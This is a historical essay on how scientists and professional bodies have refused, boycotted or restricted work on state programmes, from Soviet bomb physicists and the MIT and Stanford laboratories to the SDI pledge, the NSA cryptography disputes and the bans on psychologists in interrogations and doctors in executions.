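Kapitsa's demand for a scientist's signature would have given scientists more authority over a weapons programme than any American group asked for, although he wanted it to build the bomb faster and more cheaply. The Soviet state could turn him down because it had Kurchatov, several teams working on the same problems and detailed American designs from its spies. Beria's system also depended on keeping any single scientist from becoming essential.

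Soviet physicists who refused more quietly suffered less for it. According to Holloway, people could decline to join the bomb project, and Andrei Sakharov did so a couple of times before he was drawn into work on the hydrogen bomb. Explaining such a refusal in public would have been dangerous.

### The cancelled Soviet physics conference

In August 1948 Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, announced at a conference that the Communist Party backed him, and Soviet geneticists had to recant. Some university physicists hoped to repeat his success against the elite physicists of the Academy of Sciences. They prepared a conference at which they would accuse leading academicians, many of them Jewish, of philosophical idealism and servility to the West. It was due to open on 21 March 1949 with 600 delegates but never took place.

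For decades, physicists said that Stalin called off the meeting because Kurchatov had warned Beria that the bomb depended on relativity and quantum mechanics, the theories under attack. In a different version, told by Kurchatov's deputy Igor Golovin and reported second hand by Kowalski, Beria suggested the purge and Kurchatov objected. *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter, 2009), a review of Ethan Pollock's archival study of Stalinist science, repeats Stalin's alleged reply: "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later."

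Holloway accepted the story in his history of the Soviet bomb. Kojevnikov thought in 1991 that Kurchatov had probably intervened, but he changed his mind in *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), having found no document to support the story. Nobody could safely argue, even in private, that correct philosophy might damage correct physics. Kurchatov also had little standing in March 1949, five months before his first successful test.

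The records Kojevnikov did find show the party's Central Committee Secretariat agreeing on 9 April to postpone the conference without setting a new date. They contain no sign that Beria or Stalin was involved. Kojevnikov suspects a manoeuvre by Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy. Vavilov's signature is missing from the request for a new date in May, and he was apparently in the room on other business when the Secretariat decided.

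According to Baxter, Pollock found no explicit reason in the archives either. Baxter still thinks the bomb is the obvious explanation, because the Soviet leaders could not have had a nuclear weapon without quantum physics. This argument relies on motive and assumes that the conference would have banned quantum theory. Kojevnikov read the draft resolution and concluded that it would instead have changed who held power in Soviet physics.

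There is better evidence that the bomb protected individual scientists. Kojevnikov notes that the accusers left alone people who worked on the project. According to The Independent's *Obituary* of Yuli Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, he could stop a colleague's exile by telephoning Beria and explaining that he needed the man. The physicist Lev Landau joked that the survival of Soviet physics was the first successful case of nuclear deterrence. Holloway notes that Beria protected his scientists, including Jews, only while they were useful.

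Physicists whom the Soviet state badly needed won safety and some intellectual freedom. The state granted these out of self-interest, and they did not set back the bomb programme. There is no sign that any of these physicists used this protection to win limits on the weapon or to tell the public about it.

### Eighteen West German scientists

In 1957 Konrad Adenauer's government wanted nuclear arms for West Germany's new army. Several scientists, including Otto Hahn, a discoverer of fission, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, first tried to dissuade the defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, in private. According to the University of Göttingen, they gave up on private persuasion after Adenauer played down the danger of tactical nuclear weapons on 5 April. A week later 18 scientists published a declaration, mostly written by Weizsäcker.

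The *Göttingen Declaration* (1957) stated publicly that each tactical nuclear weapon had about the destructive force of the Hiroshima bomb, and it called on West Germany to give up nuclear weapons voluntarily. Its signers refused to take part "in the production, the tests, or the application of atomic weapons" but promised to keep working on peaceful nuclear energy.

Adenauer met some of the scientists, issued a conciliatory joint statement with them and won an absolute majority in the September election. In March 1958 parliament voted to equip the army with weapons that could carry nuclear warheads, though the warheads stayed under American control. The scientists' refusal did the government little harm, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its soil and could rely on American ones. Their refusal might have mattered more if Strauss's secret talks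 with France and Italy about joint nuclear weapons had succeeded, but Charles de Gaulle ended French participation in 1958. West Germany's treaty promise and its dependence on its allies are enough to explain why it never built a bomb.

The signers may have wanted more than a change in defence policy. In a doctoral thesis on the declaration, Lorenz analyses it partly as public relations for nuclear physicists and describes the eighteen as a "blocked elite", people of high standing without a corresponding role in government. Their promise to keep working on nuclear energy protected the research the state did want from them, and therefore their funding.

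They did succeed in informing the public. Newspapers widely reported the comparison with Hiroshima, and a mass campaign against nuclear arms followed in 1958. Adenauer criticised the signers but did not remove them from their posts. They had broken no secrecy law, because every specialist already knew what they had disclosed. Like the American academics who later boycotted missile-defence research, most of them worked at universities or research institutes, and the government could not silence them by withdrawing a clearance.

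## Archival history: universities, missile defence and code-making, 1969 to 2014

A professor who turns down military money risks far less than the junior Manhattan Project staff who objected. But a government that needs a laboratory's engineers may not need the professors on the same campus. American academics faced this problem at MIT and Stanford in 1969, and again in 1985, when thousands refused to work on missile defence.

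### The laboratories at MIT and Stanford

In the late 1960s MIT managed two large laboratories funded mostly by the government. Lincoln Laboratory worked mainly on radar and electronics. The Instrumentation Laboratory, founded by the engineer Charles Stark Draper, designed inertial guidance, which lets a missile or spacecraft steer by its own gyroscopes without outside signals. It employed more than 2,000 people, about half of whom worked for NASA because the laboratory also worked on guidance for the Apollo Moon missions. Opponents focused on its work for Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that could send several warheads to separate targets.

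In December 1968, 50 senior MIT professors, including the heads of biology, chemistry and physics, signed a statement on the misuse of science (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Founding Document*, 1968). Students meanwhile planned a research strike for 4 March 1969. According to Bunk, the professors persuaded MIT to endorse a day of reflection instead, which greatly weakened the strike. Physics Today (1969) reported that researchers on at least 16 other campuses held events that day, while a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago organised a 16-hour "work-in" against the protest. A single day without research, announced weeks ahead, did the Pentagon no harm, but the organisers formed two groups that carried on afterwards, the professors' Union of Concerned Scientists and the students' Science Action Coordinating Committee.

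The students wanted MIT either to give up the two laboratories or to convert them to unclassified civilian work, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week Eight Reading Guide* (2019). On 21 April they asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on weapons research. He refused, but he appointed a panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school. MIT accepted no new classified projects while the panel deliberated.

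The panel advised MIT to keep the laboratories, move them towards civilian work and reduce secrecy. Time's *Universities* reported that all its members thought Poseidon improper for a university laboratory now that it was past basic research, but that they disagreed about vertical take-off aircraft. The majority thought such aircraft could carry commuters between cities, while Noam Chomsky, the linguist and anti-war campaigner, expected armies to use them mainly against rebels in poor countries.

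In October 1969 MIT's executive committee decided that the institute should not take on new work designing weapons for deployment, though it could still advance technology with military uses. Johnson then told the faculty that the laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance would not be renewed (The Harvard Crimson, 1969). Draper retired as director and warned that without enough civilian money some researchers would leave for better-paid jobs (The Harvard Crimson, *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969).

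MIT also set up a committee under the chemist John Sheehan to check every research proposal from both laboratories against the new rule. Staff called it the "Morals Committee". It held up a proposal to design the guidance system for Trident I, the planned successor to the Poseidon missile, because it doubted that the work met the rule. For a few months, a group of academics could see a weapons laboratory's plans and stop them before they reached the Navy. No other campaign in this section won as much control over a military programme.

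This control did not last. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory, by then renamed after Draper. MIT would keep Lincoln, whose work a vice-president described as "not so close to the hardware", according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. The Draper Laboratory became an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973.

The separation barely affected the weapons work. The Navy gave the laboratory overall responsibility for Trident I's guidance in 1971, before the separation was complete, and deployed the missile in 1979. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998) adds that the government agreed to transfer every existing contract to the new corporation. The Pentagon's research chief, John Foster, helped arrange the transfer and later joined the laboratory's board. The laboratory later worked on missile defence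 and on guidance for the MX, a land-based missile with up to ten warheads. It had every reason to dwell on success in *Draper at 25*, its own anniversary history, but nobody disputes that the Navy got its missile. It is unknown whether the committee's delay held up the Navy.

The critics lost influence once Draper was independent, because Sheehan's committee no longer read its proposals and the laboratory's managers could make decisions without the university. Many student activists had opposed separation because MIT could redirect a laboratory only while it owned it. Ties between the two remained close. In 1979 a third of Draper's directors had MIT affiliations and more than 300 MIT students worked, studied or did research at the laboratory, according to Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*. Protesters gathered outside the building every week. In 1983 they and others persuaded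 enough residents to force a referendum on making Cambridge nuclear-free, which would have threatened the laboratory's work there, but voters rejected it by 60 to 40 per cent.

MIT kept its own campus largely free of secret research. In 2002 a faculty panel still advised against storing classified material on campus and suggested that professors who needed it use Lincoln or Draper, MIT News reported. The restriction had lasted more than thirty years, partly because people who wanted to do secret work could do it nearby.

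Stanford's protesters first won disclosure. In May 1966, after news of secret CIA contracts elsewhere, they pressed the university into admitting that its electronics laboratories had run a CIA-sponsored surveillance study for eight years. The university's president ordered a full account of classified research on campus. A faculty committee studied the subject for a year and largely approved the existing arrangements. *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993) quotes Frederick Terman, who defended the contracts, warning that bans were easy to get round. Terman's example was Harvard, which publicly forbade classified research while its professors did it as consultants or through MIT.

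The protesters' main target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory that the university founded in 1946. It had 1,500 professional staff, compared with about 1,000 university faculty, and held $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969. From 1965, activists used underground newspapers to publish details of its work on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency, apparently with help from insiders.

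On 3 April 1969 a coalition of protesters demanded an end to classified research at both institutions. Six days later its members occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days and used its print shop to publish pamphlets about the laboratory's contracts. On 24 April the academic senate adopted rules that effectively ended classified research on campus and disqualified about $2 million of contracts.

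In May the trustees decided to sell SRI. A majority of an official committee had recommended a sale with clauses forbidding chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. SRI's staff opposed any restrictions, and the trustees imposed none. In return for its independence, SRI would pay the university 1 per cent of its revenue, up to a total of $25 million. When one of the campus laboratories closed that autumn, 25 of its staff moved to SRI with $800,000 of contracts, and six others started businesses.

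Neither campaign had much influence over the people the military needed. The Navy depended on Draper's engineers, and the Army and Air Force on SRI's, and most of these people wanted to continue. The students and professors could make the work unwelcome on campus, but they could not withhold the labour it required.

In October 1969, Stanford students started a course on the university's ties to the Pentagon. They interviewed professors and military officials, searched the Pentagon's computer index of research contracts, and compiled a file on about 100 contracts. Many professors had described their work as fundamental science, while the officials who monitored the same contracts described narrower military uses. The students didn't have to threaten a strike to learn this, because the records were open to anyone who knew where to look.

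### The missile-defence pledge

In March 1983, President Reagan proposed making nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete" by building a shield against them. The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was to cost $26 billion over five years, and critics called it Star Wars. In spring 1985 its science office, run by James Ionson, began recruiting academics and soon received about 3,000 inquiries.

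Ionson told university researchers that their participation would lend SDI "prestige and credibility" and encourage Congress to pay for it, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists* (1985). MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly objected that SDI was using universities as political instruments, and said that contracts with individual MIT researchers did not mean that MIT endorsed the programme. In an interview for Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus*, Ionson later dismissed the idea that he had set up the office partly to win support on campuses as "absolute garbage".

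If officials wanted academics mainly for their names, academics could withhold something valuable even if others could do their research. David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell University, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, started a petition on this basis in mid-1985. Its first version stated that the political acceptance of the Strategic Defense Initiative depended "crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", as Physics Today (1985) reported. John Kogut and Michael Weissman began a similar drive at the University of Illinois, and the two groups merged their texts.

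Thomsen's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (2018) reprints the joint version of the pledge from a status report that Gronlund released in May 1986. The signers first argue that nobody could build a shield reliable enough to protect the population, and that a weaker one would make the Soviet Union build more missiles. They then object that SDI money would bring secrecy to universities, because officials admitted that they might classify any unclassified project that succeeded. Next they argue that any researcher who accepts the money, even one who opposes the programme, helps make it acceptable in Congress. After these arguments they promise, "we pledge neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", and say they hope to persuade the public and Congress.

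The pledge therefore combined a refusal with a demand that Congress stop supporting the programme. The signers did not ask SDI officials to reveal anything or to accept limits.

By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed, according to Physics Today (1985). Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986) reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students across the country had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities of the faculty in 59 physics departments. By September 1986, the signers included 57 per cent of professors in the top 20 physics departments, according to an item from that month reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*. This was a much larger share of a profession's leading members than any petition against a military AI contract has attracted.

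However, engineers were more useful to SDI than physicists, and they were less likely to sign the pledge. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts. One Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used SDI money for research on growing semiconductor crystals. Simon Worden, an aide to the programme's director, pointed out that very little SDI research was basic and that only a small percentage of people in technical fields had signed. Steven Weinberg, one of the most famous signers, was a particle theorist who would probably never have sought SDI money anyway.

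Work that academics refused could also go to government and industrial laboratories. A faculty committee at MIT later found that SDI funded a small share of research on campus but a large share of Lincoln Laboratory's programme, according to MIT News. The Draper Laboratory worked on pointing and tracking technology for beam weapons. MIT's arrangements for both laboratories after 1969 gave the Pentagon an alternative to the campus.

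Staff at such laboratories could not easily join the pledge because they seldom controlled where their funding came from. For some, signing would have amounted to a promise to resign. About a dozen scientists, including the Nobel laureates Philip Anderson and Robert Wilson, instead circulated a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, with no promise to refuse work. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories who helped sponsor the letter, wanted to counter official suggestions that opponents were outside the scientific mainstream.

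Supporters of the Strategic Defense Initiative in the Pentagon could retaliate against critics by withholding research funding. In July 1985 Donald Hicks, the nominee for Pentagon under secretary for research, told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research. Physicists had to take the remark seriously because the Pentagon controlled 73 per cent of federal research and development money in 1986, according to the American Physical Society's public affairs director.

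Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, an MIT professor with deep concerns about SDI's goals, warned against pressing colleagues to take part. At Cornell, some opponents of SDI first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus, and a vice-president thought they dropped the idea because it would have set a dangerous precedent. Cornell instead required researchers who applied for SDI money to state in writing that the university allowed no classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. These conditions were modest, but the university could enforce them on its own, and they addressed two of the pledge's three complaints.

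In *Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton argues that the boycott's organisers chose language that challenged military funding of universities while still fitting the institutions they worked in, and that this both helped and limited them. People who signed the pledge as "working scientists and engineers", for example, claimed an authority that ordinary protesters lacked, but they also had to respect their colleagues' freedom to choose their own research.

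### What refusal added to technical criticism

David Parnas, a computer scientist who had advised the Pentagon for more than a decade, joined an SDI panel on computing in May 1985. The panel had nine members, each paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). He resigned on 28 June.

Parnas sent eight short essays with his letter and published them that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that SDI would need an enormous network of computers to track thousands of objects and direct weapons at them within minutes, and that it would have to work the first time. The only realistic test of the software would be a nuclear attack, so programmers would have no chance to find and repair serious faults through use, as they normally do.

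Parnas held a security clearance, but his reasons for resigning depended on general knowledge about software, so he could publish them without revealing secrets, and anyone who understood programming could check his argument. That made his resignation far more useful to outsiders than Joseph Rotblat's silent departure from Los Alamos. In a 1987 interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas said he had left because he felt the public was being misled.

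The panel continued its work after Parnas resigned, and in December 1985 it reported that the software was feasible if designers used a looser, less centralised system than the one contractors had been planning. The remaining members therefore disagreed with Parnas about feasibility but shared some of his worries about the original design.

Other technical criticism came from people who had not refused SDI work. Aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people involved in the programme. They found nothing to justify officials' claims of "genuine breakthroughs" and attributed changes in the programme to technical failures rather than budget cuts, according to Physics Today (1986). This information reached Congress because people inside SDI were still there to be interviewed. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, working with official cooperation, found that knowledge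 of lasers and particle beams was too limited to judge whether they could work in a missile shield, according to The Scientist's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*.

A 1986 poll helps show how these criticisms differed from the boycott. The Union of Concerned Scientists, founded during the MIT protests, paid a polling company to interview 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Respondents opposed deploying SDI by 62 to 23 per cent, and 83 per cent thought the Soviet Union could defeat any system that worked against current weapons. But they favoured basic laboratory research on SDI by 77 to 21 per cent. Most physicists evidently thought the shield was a bad idea but did not object to the research, so a campaign against accepting research money could represent only some of them.

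Congress appropriated about $2.8 billion for SDI for 1986 against Reagan's request of $3.7 billion, and about $3.2 billion for 1987 against $4.8 billion. These were still large increases on the $1.4 billion of 1985, and they came while the pledge was gathering signatures. The signers may have helped to slow the growth, but legislators also had a budget deficit, arms-control treaties and the technical reports to consider, and nobody has been able to separate the pledge's influence from that of these other factors.

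The technical critics seem to have had most of the effect on what legislators believed, since they supplied the arguments. The boycott probably drew more attention to those arguments and made it harder for officials to present universities as supporters, but it did not leave SDI short of people. The collapse of the Soviet Union and the failure of several of the technologies are enough to explain why the United States never built the shield.

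The campaign also led to a vote by the American Mathematical Society (AMS) in 1988 on its relations with the military. About 7,000 members voted, nearly twice as many as usually voted for the society's officers. Fifty-seven per cent supported a resolution that the society would "lend no support to the Star Wars program", according to Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military*. The resolution barred the society's representatives from seeking SDI money but left individual members free to accept it.

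### The cryptographers and the National Security Agency

By the time physicists were refusing to do research for the state, other academics had already fought to publish research that the state would have preferred to keep secret. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, once had almost complete control of American cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never shared a secret communicate privately. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a practical version the next year. According to Corrigan-Gibbs's *Keeping Secrets*, the NSA feared that publishing such work would seriously harm its intelligence operations.

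In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body that published much of this research. He warned that authors who presented papers on codes at international meetings might be breaking export law, which covered technical information about weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Officially he was writing as a private citizen. Hellman and his students were due to speak at a meeting that October. Stanford's lawyer thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student, so Hellman presented the students' papers while they stood beside him. The government prosecuted no one.

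The government then used patent law to try to keep two inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a device for encrypting data. Six months later, in 1978, the Patent Office told him that the government had invoked the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and that he could be punished for disclosing the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) includes his case in an appendix on the dispute. A group of inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a device that scrambled telephone calls. Davida's university protested, newspapers took up both cases, and the government withdrew both orders within months.

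In August 1980 the New York Times reported that the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency that funds most academic mathematics and computer science, was blocking money for research on codes. Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that the NSA wanted to fund some of the proposals itself. This worried researchers because an intelligence agency could make its grants conditional on a right to review papers, which the foundation normally did not do.

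By then each side had reasons to settle. The NSA could not be sure of winning in court or in Congress. The Justice Department had privately advised in 1978 that using export rules to control academic publication was probably unconstitutional, and the House Committee on Government Operations (1980) devoted more than 50 pages of a report to the dispute. The academics could publish, but they had to worry about further secrecy orders, lost grants and a new law that might give the agency clear powers. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, had been calling publicly for some form of control since 1979.

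The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought the two sides together in a Public Cryptography Study Group. In early 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and a small advisory committee would hear disputes, but authors could publish anyway. A leading computing journal published the recommendations as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (Denning, 1981). Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review was unnecessary and dangerous to academic freedom.

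The academics gave up very little. The NSA saw some papers early and could make requests, but it could not compel anyone. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, a law journal article, concluded that the voluntary system had failed and that Congress should legislate. Researchers with government contracts had less freedom, because some contracts required review before publication. These clauses were still causing conflict in the 1990s, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

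The cryptographers' leverage came from the NSA's need for their silence rather than their labour, since the agency had its own mathematicians. It could get that silence only if all of them agreed, in every country where people did the research. The physicists' secrecy pact had ended in 1939 for the same reason, when one laboratory refused. Unlike the physicists by 1940, the cryptographers faced no wartime danger that pressed them to agree, and they could see that banks and computer users needed good codes.

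They won no disclosure about the NSA's work, but they made it possible for outsiders to check some of it. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that a random-number generator in a US government standard could contain a back door. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict, and whoever chose certain constants in the standard might be able to predict those numbers. The warning received little attention until 2013, when documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was the standard's sole author and had worked behind the scenes to get it adopted, according to a passage from the journalist John Bohannon in Simanaitis (2015). The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had issued the standard, withdrew its support in April 2014.

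### Mathematicians after Snowden

Snowden's documents also showed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records on a massive scale. This put mathematicians in an awkward position, because the NSA describes itself as the largest employer of mathematicians in the United States. The Dish's *The Ethics Of Mathematicians* (2013) quotes an AMS official's estimate that the agency hired 30 to 40 a year. The agency also funded grants and sabbaticals. Here the state did depend on academics to train its recruits and to lend it experienced researchers.

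In November 2013 Alexander Beilinson, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, called on the American Mathematical Society to cut all ties with the NSA. Tom Leinster, a mathematician at the University of Edinburgh, publicised the proposal in *Severing Ties with the NSA* (Leinster, 2013) and went further in an article for New Scientist. According to Boing Boing (2014), he suggested that mathematicians refuse to work for the NSA or its British counterpart, GCHQ, that universities deny them leave to do so, and that mathematical societies reject the agencies' job advertisements and even expel members who worked on mass surveillance.

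The AMS did not cut its ties with the NSA. Its leaders replied that the grants excluded cryptology and classified research, and that they believed most members supported the programme. The society's journal, the *Notices*, published both criticism of the agency, including Keith Devlin's *The NSA: A Betrayal of Trust* (2014), and defences of it. In February 2015 the journal printed a letter by Leinster entitled *The AMS Must Justify Its Support of the NSA*. Slashdot summarised the outcome in the headline *Mathematicians Uncomfortable With Ties To NSA, But Not Pulling Back*.

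By contrast, the same society had voted clearly against supporting SDI in 1988. Few mathematicians had relied on SDI, whereas the NSA had been hiring their students and funding their research for years. Many people who knew the agency best could not discuss their work there. Phillip Rogaway, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, who had sworn not to take NSA money, explained his colleagues' silence less charitably: "Most have never met a funding source they do not like."

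Some mathematicians did reconsider working for the NSA. In *Breach of Trust*, Bohannon interviewed one who had felt morally obliged to help the agency after a terrorist attack and had left university research several times to do so. Bohannon reported that the moral question had become less clear for some mathematicians and that recruiting had become more complicated. He did not indicate that the agency was running short of people.

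The campaigners had some small successes in getting information. Leinster writes in *Should Mathematicians Cooperate with GCHQ?* (2014) that he spent nearly three months asking the London Mathematical Society about its connections with GCHQ before he got an answer. In the *Notices* of February 2015, the NSA's director of research, Michael Wertheimer, conceded that the agency should have stopped supporting the suspect random-number generator once outside researchers had found the possible back door, and called its failure to do so regrettable. He did not say whether the NSA had put a back door there.

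## Comparison cases: professions that barred their members from state programmes

Two American professional bodies tried to keep their members out of state programmes. The American Psychological Association (APA) barred psychologists from national security interrogations, and the American Board of Anesthesiology barred anaesthesiologists from executions. The American Mathematical Society voted in 1988 to lend no support to missile defence, but its members remained free to accept funding for it. The American Anthropological Association condemned an army programme that employed anthropologists but had no means of keeping them out of it.

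A profession-wide ban can solve the free-riding problem, in which some members take jobs that others refuse. It works only if members have something to lose by breaking it and the state cannot easily use people from outside the profession.

### Psychologists and interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the Defense Department used what the Bush administration called "enhanced interrogation techniques". These included sleep deprivation, painful standing positions and, at the CIA, waterboarding. Psychologists helped design and monitor the programmes, and their involvement gave the government legal cover as well as expertise. Secret Justice Department opinions held that the CIA's programme was lawful partly because health professionals monitored it, according to the Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy*. Officials relied on psychologists more than psychiatrists partly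 because the American Psychiatric Association had stricter ethics rules.

In June 2005 a task force of the American Psychological Association (APA) met for three days and concluded that psychologists could ethically take part in national security interrogations. The APA's board adopted the task force's 12 guidelines within a week. Critics suspected for years that the Pentagon had shaped them. In November 2014, after a book by the journalist James Risen revived the charge, the board hired a team of lawyers led by David Hoffman to investigate. They reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people.

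The *Independent Review Report to APA* (2015) concluded that the American Psychological Association's ethics director, Stephen Behnke, and other officials had colluded with defence officials to keep its guidelines on interrogations no stricter than the Pentagon's own. In the three years after the guidelines were adopted, Behnke worked secretly with the Pentagon to defeat attempts by the association's council to ban members from taking part in interrogations at Guantánamo Bay. He cleared public statements in advance with Morgan Banks, a senior army psychologist. The report found no evidence that APA officials knew of the abusive programme, but concluded that they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out.

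The lawyers attributed this to the profession's dependence on the state. The Defense Department is one of the country's largest employers of psychologists and funds much of their research. It had also trained some of them to prescribe psychiatric drugs, a privilege the profession wanted. In 2005 it was deciding how far psychologists and psychiatrists could each take part in interrogations, and the association wanted psychologists to keep the lead. Scarce researchers can put pressure on a government that needs them, but in this case the government could withhold things the profession wanted.

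The review was also a rare disclosure about a secret programme. The association could publish it without the Pentagon's consent because the emails were its own. But the lawyers had no security clearances and could not compel witnesses, and government agencies had not answered some of their requests by the time they finished. Their findings are still disputed. Three retired military psychologists sued for defamation (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Banks v. Hoffman*, 2023), and appeal judges revived the suit in May 2026. The judges thought a jury might read an army guidance document of March 2005 as contradicting the report, though they did not rule that the report was wrong. In a brief supporting the defendants, the Reporters Committee (2026) asked the full court to rehear the case, warning that the decision would discourage journalists who work from complex documents. The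 decision might also discourage professional bodies from publishing investigations of themselves.

Under the American Psychological Association's *Resolution to Amend the 2006 and 2013 Council Resolutions*, adopted in August 2015, psychologists may not "conduct, supervise, be in the presence of, or otherwise assist" a national security interrogation. The resolution defines these interrogations by who holds the prisoner, so members do not have to judge whether a particular session is abusive. Ordinary police questioning, where suspects have full constitutional rights, is exempt. Psychologists may still advise on general policy for humane questioning. At Guantánamo they may treat American troops, but they may work with detainees only if they work directly for the detainees or for an independent human rights body.

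NPR (2015) reported that the resolution set policy but did not change the association's ethics code. Someone could still ask the association to investigate a member who violated the policy. The stronger threat came from the states, many of which use the association's code in deciding who may hold a psychologist's licence. In December 2015 General John Kelly, whose command included Guantánamo, ordered psychologists to stop working with detainees. His spokeswoman said he would not put their credentials at risk.

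This is good evidence that the ban caused the change. Pentagon officials said it did, and the order closely followed the new rules. Psychologists stopped observing interviews with detainees and left the prison's mental health unit, but continued to treat troops. The military lost little in practice, because only six psychologists served at the prison at a time, and psychiatrists, nurses and navy medics replaced them in the mental health unit. Officials said interrogations at the prison had already ended, leaving only interviews that detainees requested. The ban came ten years after the guidelines, and by then the state had little need for the work it prohibited.

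The Pentagon still objected, mainly because psychologists could no longer treat detainees. In January 2016 it asked the association to reconsider, according to OODA Loop's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* (2016). Some military psychologists complained that the ban was so broad that they could hardly work in national security, while its supporters answered that narrower rules had left loopholes. In 2018 the association's council rejected, by two to one, a proposal to let military psychologists treat detainees who wanted treatment, according to The Intercept (2018). In an earlier memo, the proposal's supporters had also sought to let psychologists back into the "policy and practice of humane interrogations", which suggests the opponents were right to worry about loopholes.

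### Doctors and executions

Lethal injection requires medical skills, but the American Medical Association has opposed doctors' involvement for decades. Some doctors have always been willing to take part. Alan Doerhoff, a Missouri doctor, oversaw more than 50 executions, according to the ABA Journal's *Laws Shield Executioners*.

In 2006 California executed prisoners with a sedative, then a drug that paralyses the muscles, then one that stops the heart. If the sedative failed, the prisoner could be in agony and unable to show it. Lawyers for Michael Morales, who was due to be executed on 21 February, pointed to state records suggesting that at least six earlier prisoners might have been conscious. On 14 February a federal judge, Jeremy Fogel, told the state either to deal with the problem with the drugs or to have medical experts confirm that Morales was unconscious before he was given the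 second drug.

The state first proposed that the prison's warden do the checking. A spokesman for the state's attorney general said the warden was qualified to "a lay-person standard", according to Human Rights Watch, and the judge quickly rejected the idea. The state then found two anaesthesiologists. The day before the execution was due, an appeal court's opinion raised the possibility that they would have to intervene personally, New Hampshire Public Radio (2006) reported. They withdrew hours before the execution was due to begin. In a statement read out by a prison spokesman, who did not name them, they called the task "ethically unacceptable".

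The refusal stopped that execution, and California has not scheduled another since, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Twenty Years Since the Last Scheduled Execution in California*. The two doctors' refusal does not explain the whole twenty-year gap, because in December 2006 Fogel ruled that the state's procedure was flawed enough to risk unconstitutional executions, and in 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom declared a moratorium. The doctors' leverage also came largely from the judge, since the state would not have needed them if he had accepted the warden.

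The two doctors had agreed to take part despite the American Medical Association's position and changed their minds when the job changed, so the medical societies did not make them refuse. The societies protested but set no penalty for doctors who ignored them, and the first attempt to add one failed. In January 2007 North Carolina's medical board, which licenses doctors, threatened to discipline any who helped with an execution. The state's prison department sued. A 1909 law required a doctor to be present, and in May 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled by four to three that the board had exceeded its powers, according to American Medical News' *N.C. court overturns ban on doctor participation in executions* (2009). No other state board had such a policy.

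In Georgia, doctors who asked the state medical board to discipline colleagues for taking part in executions lost in court because they had no standing, and state law already provided that taking part in one was not practising medicine. Alper (2009) concluded in *The Role of State Medical Boards in Regulating Physician Participation in Executions* that medical boards' role was "quite circumscribed" in most states with the death penalty. A licensing board has only the powers that a state gives it, so it is badly placed to stop something that state has authorised.

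On 15 February 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, a private body, adopted the American Medical Association's rule against physicians taking part in executions, and it may revoke the certificate of an anaesthesiologist who breaks it. Its *Anesthesiologists and Capital Punishment* (2014) explains that the board takes no position on the death penalty. KHN's *Anesthesiologist Group To Decertify Physicians Who Help With Lethal Injections* reports that most hospitals require the certificate, though prisons do not. An anaesthesiologist who helped at one execution could therefore be shut out of work at most hospitals. In an article publicised in The Hastings Center's *Physician participation in lethal injection executions should not be banned* (2011), two ethicists argued that revoking certificates went too far, though they accepted that a voluntary association could expel members who took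 part.

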